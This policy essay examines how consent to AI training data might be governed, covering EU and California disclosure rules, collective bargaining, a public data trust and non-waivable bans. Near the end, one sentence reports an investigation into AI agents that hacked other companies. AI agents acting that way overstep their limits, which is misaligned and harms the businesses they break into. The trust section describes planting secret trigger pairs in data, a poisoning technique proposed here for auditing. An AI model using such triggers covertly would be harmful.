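Disclosure laws are meant to raise p by making developers describe their training data, since an author cannot sue over a copy she does not know about. The EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content, following the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Developers have to list the websites that supplied the most data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

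The duty to publish summaries of training data began in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duty began have until August 2027, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published no summaries in spring 2026, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* on Tech Policy Press. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the Irish research group AIAL, counted 39 from all developers five days after the enforcement powers began. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* had found 80 by early December, including at least two from each of the three companies. Some of the increase comes from new models, but the duty itself had not changed, so the enforcement powers probably explain much of it.

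The Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the EU market, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

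The summaries reveal little. AIAL grades them from A+ to F, and gave GPT-6 Astra's a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Anthropic's summary for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 got a C and a D+. The best grades went to small European developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, so at least developers of their size can write detailed summaries. In August, AIAL found that no developer had named the websites it crawled, and that most of those using Common Crawl did not say which version. The operator of the patients' forum therefore could not look up whether the forum's pages were in the training data. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* attributes part of this vagueness to the template, which accepts broad ranges where campaigners had wanted precise figures.

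California has a similar law, AB 2013, in force since January 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics the law covers, including the sources or owners of the data, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether it contains personal information. The law requires only a high-level summary. OpenAI's summary groups data from all its systems under headings such as public material, partnerships and information from users.

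Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block California's training data law in December 2025, arguing that training datasets are trade secrets "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. A federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law in March 2026. Appeal judges heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so the law still applies. xAI also argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. California replies that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Both could be right, because the law requires so little detail. A summary detailed enough to help a forum's operator would also help xAI's competitors, who could copy the same forum.

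Developers also have a more basic reason to stay vague. Honest disclosure invites lawsuits, so a developer may rationally prefer the penalty for saying too little (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*). That penalty is up to $2,500 per violation in California. It is higher in Europe, but Anthropic's settlement over pirated books came to about 30% of a year's revenue, ten times the maximum percentage the AI Act allows as a fine. Only the power to keep a model off the European market could outweigh a legal risk of that size.

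Checking the summaries is difficult too. Shen and colleagues compare them with American food labels. When officials tested random samples of food in 1994, the labels on 48% of products misstated the vitamin A and C content, and the agencies later stopped random sampling. Inspectors can at least test food, but querying a finished model cannot show whether the people in its data consented.

The paper suggests that people who want to know whether a model trained on their work need "membership access", a tool for checking whether a given document is in the training data. The woman with the rare disease could paste in her forum post and get a yes or no. No current law requires such a tool. It would raise p far more than a summary does, provided that a regulator could check its answers against the dataset.

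### Bargaining as a group

Competition pushes the price of a good towards the cost of supplying one more copy, which for text is almost nothing. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) therefore argue that writers, researchers and users should pool their rights in organisations that negotiate for them. These organisations could bargain over payment, how the developer may use the data, and what it must report back. This would lower G, because a developer could no longer play one seller off against another.

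Sellers who agree on a price can break competition law, so Vincent and colleagues want governments to issue "safe harbours", rules defining which joint ventures are lawful. A bill to give American news publishers such an exemption first went before Congress in 2018, and its 2023 version lapsed.

Developers could pay for training data through collecting societies, as cafés do for music. A café that plays records pays one society instead of every songwriter, and the society divides the money among its members. STIM, the Swedish society, began offering a licence for AI training in September 2025. Nordic countries also allow extended collective licences, under which a society can license the works of people who never joined, unless they opt out. Spain's culture ministry proposed using these for AI training in November 2024, but many creators protested and it withdrew the plan within months. The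 licence would have simplified payment, but without the opt-in that creators wanted.

Any such organisation needs a legal right to refuse, or it has nothing to sell. If American judges keep treating training on bought books as fair use, an authors' society can offer developers convenience and protection from lawsuits but can't withhold the books. The society would also have to cover most of the available substitutes, as a data strike would.

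Vincent and colleagues argue that large developers should welcome bargaining because it would give them better data and sustain journalism and research. But every developer benefits when a newspaper survives, whichever of them pays for it, so each would prefer its rivals to pay. The argument is therefore a much better reason for developers to accept a rule that binds them all than for any one of them to bargain first.

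Bargaining looks more promising for small groups with rare data. *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (2023) suggests that people could supply expert data in return for a stake in the model or a say in how it is run, and describes a hypothetical group of artists who jointly train an image model and decide who may use it. Patients who share a rare disease could do the same with their medical notes. Nobody else could offer the same data for less, and voting on the model's uses would give the patients more lasting control than signing a consent form once.

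### A public trust that owns the supply

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a national public trust that would scrape the web, clean and document the text, and license it to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. The trust would also seek the data that companies hold about their users. Its trustees would have to act in the public's interest, and the money would support artists, online communities and people who lost work to AI. As a hypothetical example, a 5% royalty on annual revenue of $20 billion would raise $1 billion a year, or about $3 for each person in the United States. This suggests why the proposal favours grants over individual payments.

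If the trust worked, a developer would gain little by collecting data in secret, because it could buy a good collection openly. But the trust would need to know that its customers trained on nothing else. Chan and colleagues propose three checks:

1. The trust hides secret pairs of inputs and replies in its data. A model trained on the data should give the secret reply to the matching input. In one earlier experiment, altering 0.01% of an image dataset was enough to make a model return a chosen caption.
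2. The developer hands over copies of the model saved at intervals during training, with a record of the data used in between. The trust repeats some of these stretches and checks that it arrives at nearly the same parameters.
3. The company that supplies the computing power compares a digital fingerprint of the model it runs for customers with that of the model the trust checked.

The first check can show that a developer used the trust's data, but it can't rule out that the developer also used other data. The second check, which repeats parts of the training run, is stronger. Suppose a developer divides a run into 1,000 stretches and uses outside data in 5% of them. If repeating a stretch always exposes outside data, repeating 50 at random catches the developer about 92% of the time (1 − 0.95^50). This adds about 5% to the computing cost, or roughly $50 million for a $1 billion run. Real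 checks would be less reliable, because a developer could fake the records, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that no method of choosing stretches yet has a formal guarantee. The third check fails if a developer runs the model on its own machines and nobody else has the final parameters.

Nobody has built such a trust for training data. Chan and colleagues mention UK Biobank as an early data trust in health. Its records have been stolen, which illustrates a problem they recognise. Training a large model through the trust's own interface would be impractical, so developers would need copies of the data. The trust could punish leaks only after discovering them.

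The trust's political weaknesses seem harder to fix than its technical ones. It could get user data by inviting people to transfer their records, which few would do, or the government could order companies to hand the records over. An order would put a whole country's posts, and perhaps its emails, under one public body. Chan and colleagues describe how a government might press the trust to supply data for an intelligence agency's model. They want the trust to be as independent as a central bank, but England's health secretary needed only new directions to widen the uses of GP data that patients had been told was collected for COVID-19.

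Such a trust might also increase the amount of data that developers use, because every licensed company could train on material that only Google or Meta holds today. The trust would constrain developers by making them pay more for data, but someone who wanted less of her data in training sets would be worse off.

### Checking the sellers

Hausenloy and colleagues propose controls along the whole supply chain, mainly to stop models from gaining dangerous capabilities. Data vendors would have to check who their customers are, as banks do, and both vendors and developers would have to report their datasets. Website operators could plant canary tokens, similar to the invented details researchers have used to trace crawlers.

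To protect consent, the identity check would also have to cover vendors, with each one proving where its data came from and what the people in it agreed to. If both sides filed reports, a regulator could compare what a vendor says it sold with what a developer says it bought, much as tax inspectors compare invoices. This would raise p most for stolen records, which a buyer currently can't tell from legitimately obtained ones.

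But the two largest sources of data, the open web and a company's own users, involve no vendor. A developer that found the paperwork burdensome could crawl more or generate synthetic data.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) suggests that regulators can detect the computing power behind a large training run more easily than the data. They could therefore require a developer to file a list of its data sources before starting such a run. A regulator would still have to check that the list was true, since the amount of computing power doesn't show which data a developer used. The paper also notes that a small model trained on specialised enough data can match a larger one, so a rule for large runs would miss a small model trained on stolen medical notes.

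### Limits that nobody can waive

A legislature can also forbid a use of data regardless of consent. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned companies from building face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the web or security cameras. The ban applies even if nobody objects, and consent does not make the scraping lawful. Maryland's privacy law, in force since October 2025, bans the sale of sensitive data, including health data, even with consent. It also limits collecting and using such data to what is strictly necessary for the service a person asked for. A chatbot company would struggle to argue that answering a Maryland user's health question requires training on her symptoms.

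These limits reduce G directly, because a company can't lawfully sell what it collects or build a product on it. They also remove the reward for designing a better consent pop-up. But as the Clearview case shows, a ban does little against a company with no assets or customers in the territory.

A ban on certain uses of data has to specify them in advance, which is easier for face databases than for general-purpose models, whose uses nobody can list. A broad ban would also override patients who want researchers to use their records. An ethics board could permit particular projects, as already happens in medical research. Other projects would stay forbidden by default, and a company would have to persuade the board instead of users tired of consent requests.

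### Would developers go elsewhere?

Critics object that a developer can avoid any national rule by training abroad. Since 2019, Japan has allowed anyone, including companies, to copy works for data analysis, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the work and the copying does not unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Singapore's 2021 copyright act has a similar exception for anyone with lawful access to a work, and it overrides contract terms that forbid such copying. A note in a memoir forbidding AI training would therefore have no more effect in Singapore than under Judge Alsup's reasoning. Both exceptions cover only copyright, so each country's personal data law still applies.

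One copyright claim has already failed because the training took place abroad. The image agency Getty sued Stability AI in London for training on its photographs, but dropped that claim during the 2025 trial because it couldn't show that the training had taken place in the UK. The judge then rejected its alternative argument that the finished model was itself an infringing copy.

The AI Act tries to close this gap by regulating the sale of the model. Developers that put a model on the EU market need a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including by respecting machine-readable refusals. A recital adds that this applies wherever the training took place, so that nobody gains an advantage in Europe from lower standards elsewhere. But a recital is not binding by itself, and copyright law normally governs only copying within its own territory, so a developer could argue that the policy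 need not cover copies made in Japan. No court has settled this. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers are already contesting the Act's reach in the AI Office's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked other companies.

The disclosure duty is easier to defend because it requires developers to publish a document, wherever they trained the model. In August 2026, AIAL could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent had published theirs too. The summaries got poor grades, but the companies were now following a European rule about models built in China. A rule tied to sales still can't bind a company willing to give up the European market. Meta withheld some Llama models from Europe in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation.

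Another objection is that strict rules give the lead in AI to countries without them. Pinsent Masons' *Let data be used to train AI, EU urged* describes an open letter in which 49 technologists, academics and executives, including Mark Zuckerberg, said that inconsistent decisions about data had made Europe less competitive. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the AI race would be over if Chinese developers had free access to data and American developers lost fair use.

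For general text, it is hard to believe that consent rules would put a country's developers behind foreign rivals, since losing some of the text hardly affects a model and licensing it would cost little compared with computing. Japan has had one of the world's most permissive copyright rules for seven years without producing a leading developer. *The Conscience Fallacy* notes that China requires training data to come from lawful sources, though Chinese vendors have sold stolen data. The objection is stronger where a rule causes delay, as when Meta waited eleven months to train on Europeans' posts, and where one country's hospitals release records that another's withhold.

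Common rules can also help developers, because a penalty that binds both firms in the two-firm game removes the fear of being undercut. Chan and colleagues make this point about companies that hire people to rate models' answers, which might hesitate to offer their workers a place in the trust for fear of losing business. A general mandate would remove that worry. The four developers that jointly backed a shared refusal signal may have reasoned similarly. Disclosure could also help if summaries were detailed enough for rivals to see one another's restraint.

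The rule works only if it covers every serious competitor and each expects regulators to enforce it. Not every developer wants the rule, as xAI's lawsuit shows, and those that do may hope its cost will shut out start-ups.

### Which proposals still depend on consent?

| Proposal | Does it need each person's agreement? | What can someone who objects do? |
|---|---|---|
| Published summaries | No | Find out, at best, which source to complain about |
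| Bargaining group | Yes, to join | Leave the group |
| Extended collective licence | No | Opt out |
| Public trust with voluntary transfer | Yes, for user data | Keep her data out of the trust |
| Public trust with compulsory transfer | No | Lobby the trustees or the government |
| Checks on vendors | No, but they can show whether she agreed | Complain, with a record to point to |
| Limits nobody can waive | No | Nothing, because the ban already covers her |

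Only voluntary trusts and bargaining groups that people can leave fully fit the ordinary meaning of consent, and even their members agree more to being represented than to any particular training run. Summaries and vendor checks don't require developers to get anyone's permission, but they make it easier to discover that a developer ignored a refusal.

A compulsory trust replaces the individual's decision with an institution's, so it is closer to Viljoen's democratic control than to consent. Limits that nobody can waive are the strictest kind of purpose rule. They count as consent-based governance only if the term is defined loosely enough to include rules about why someone collected the data.
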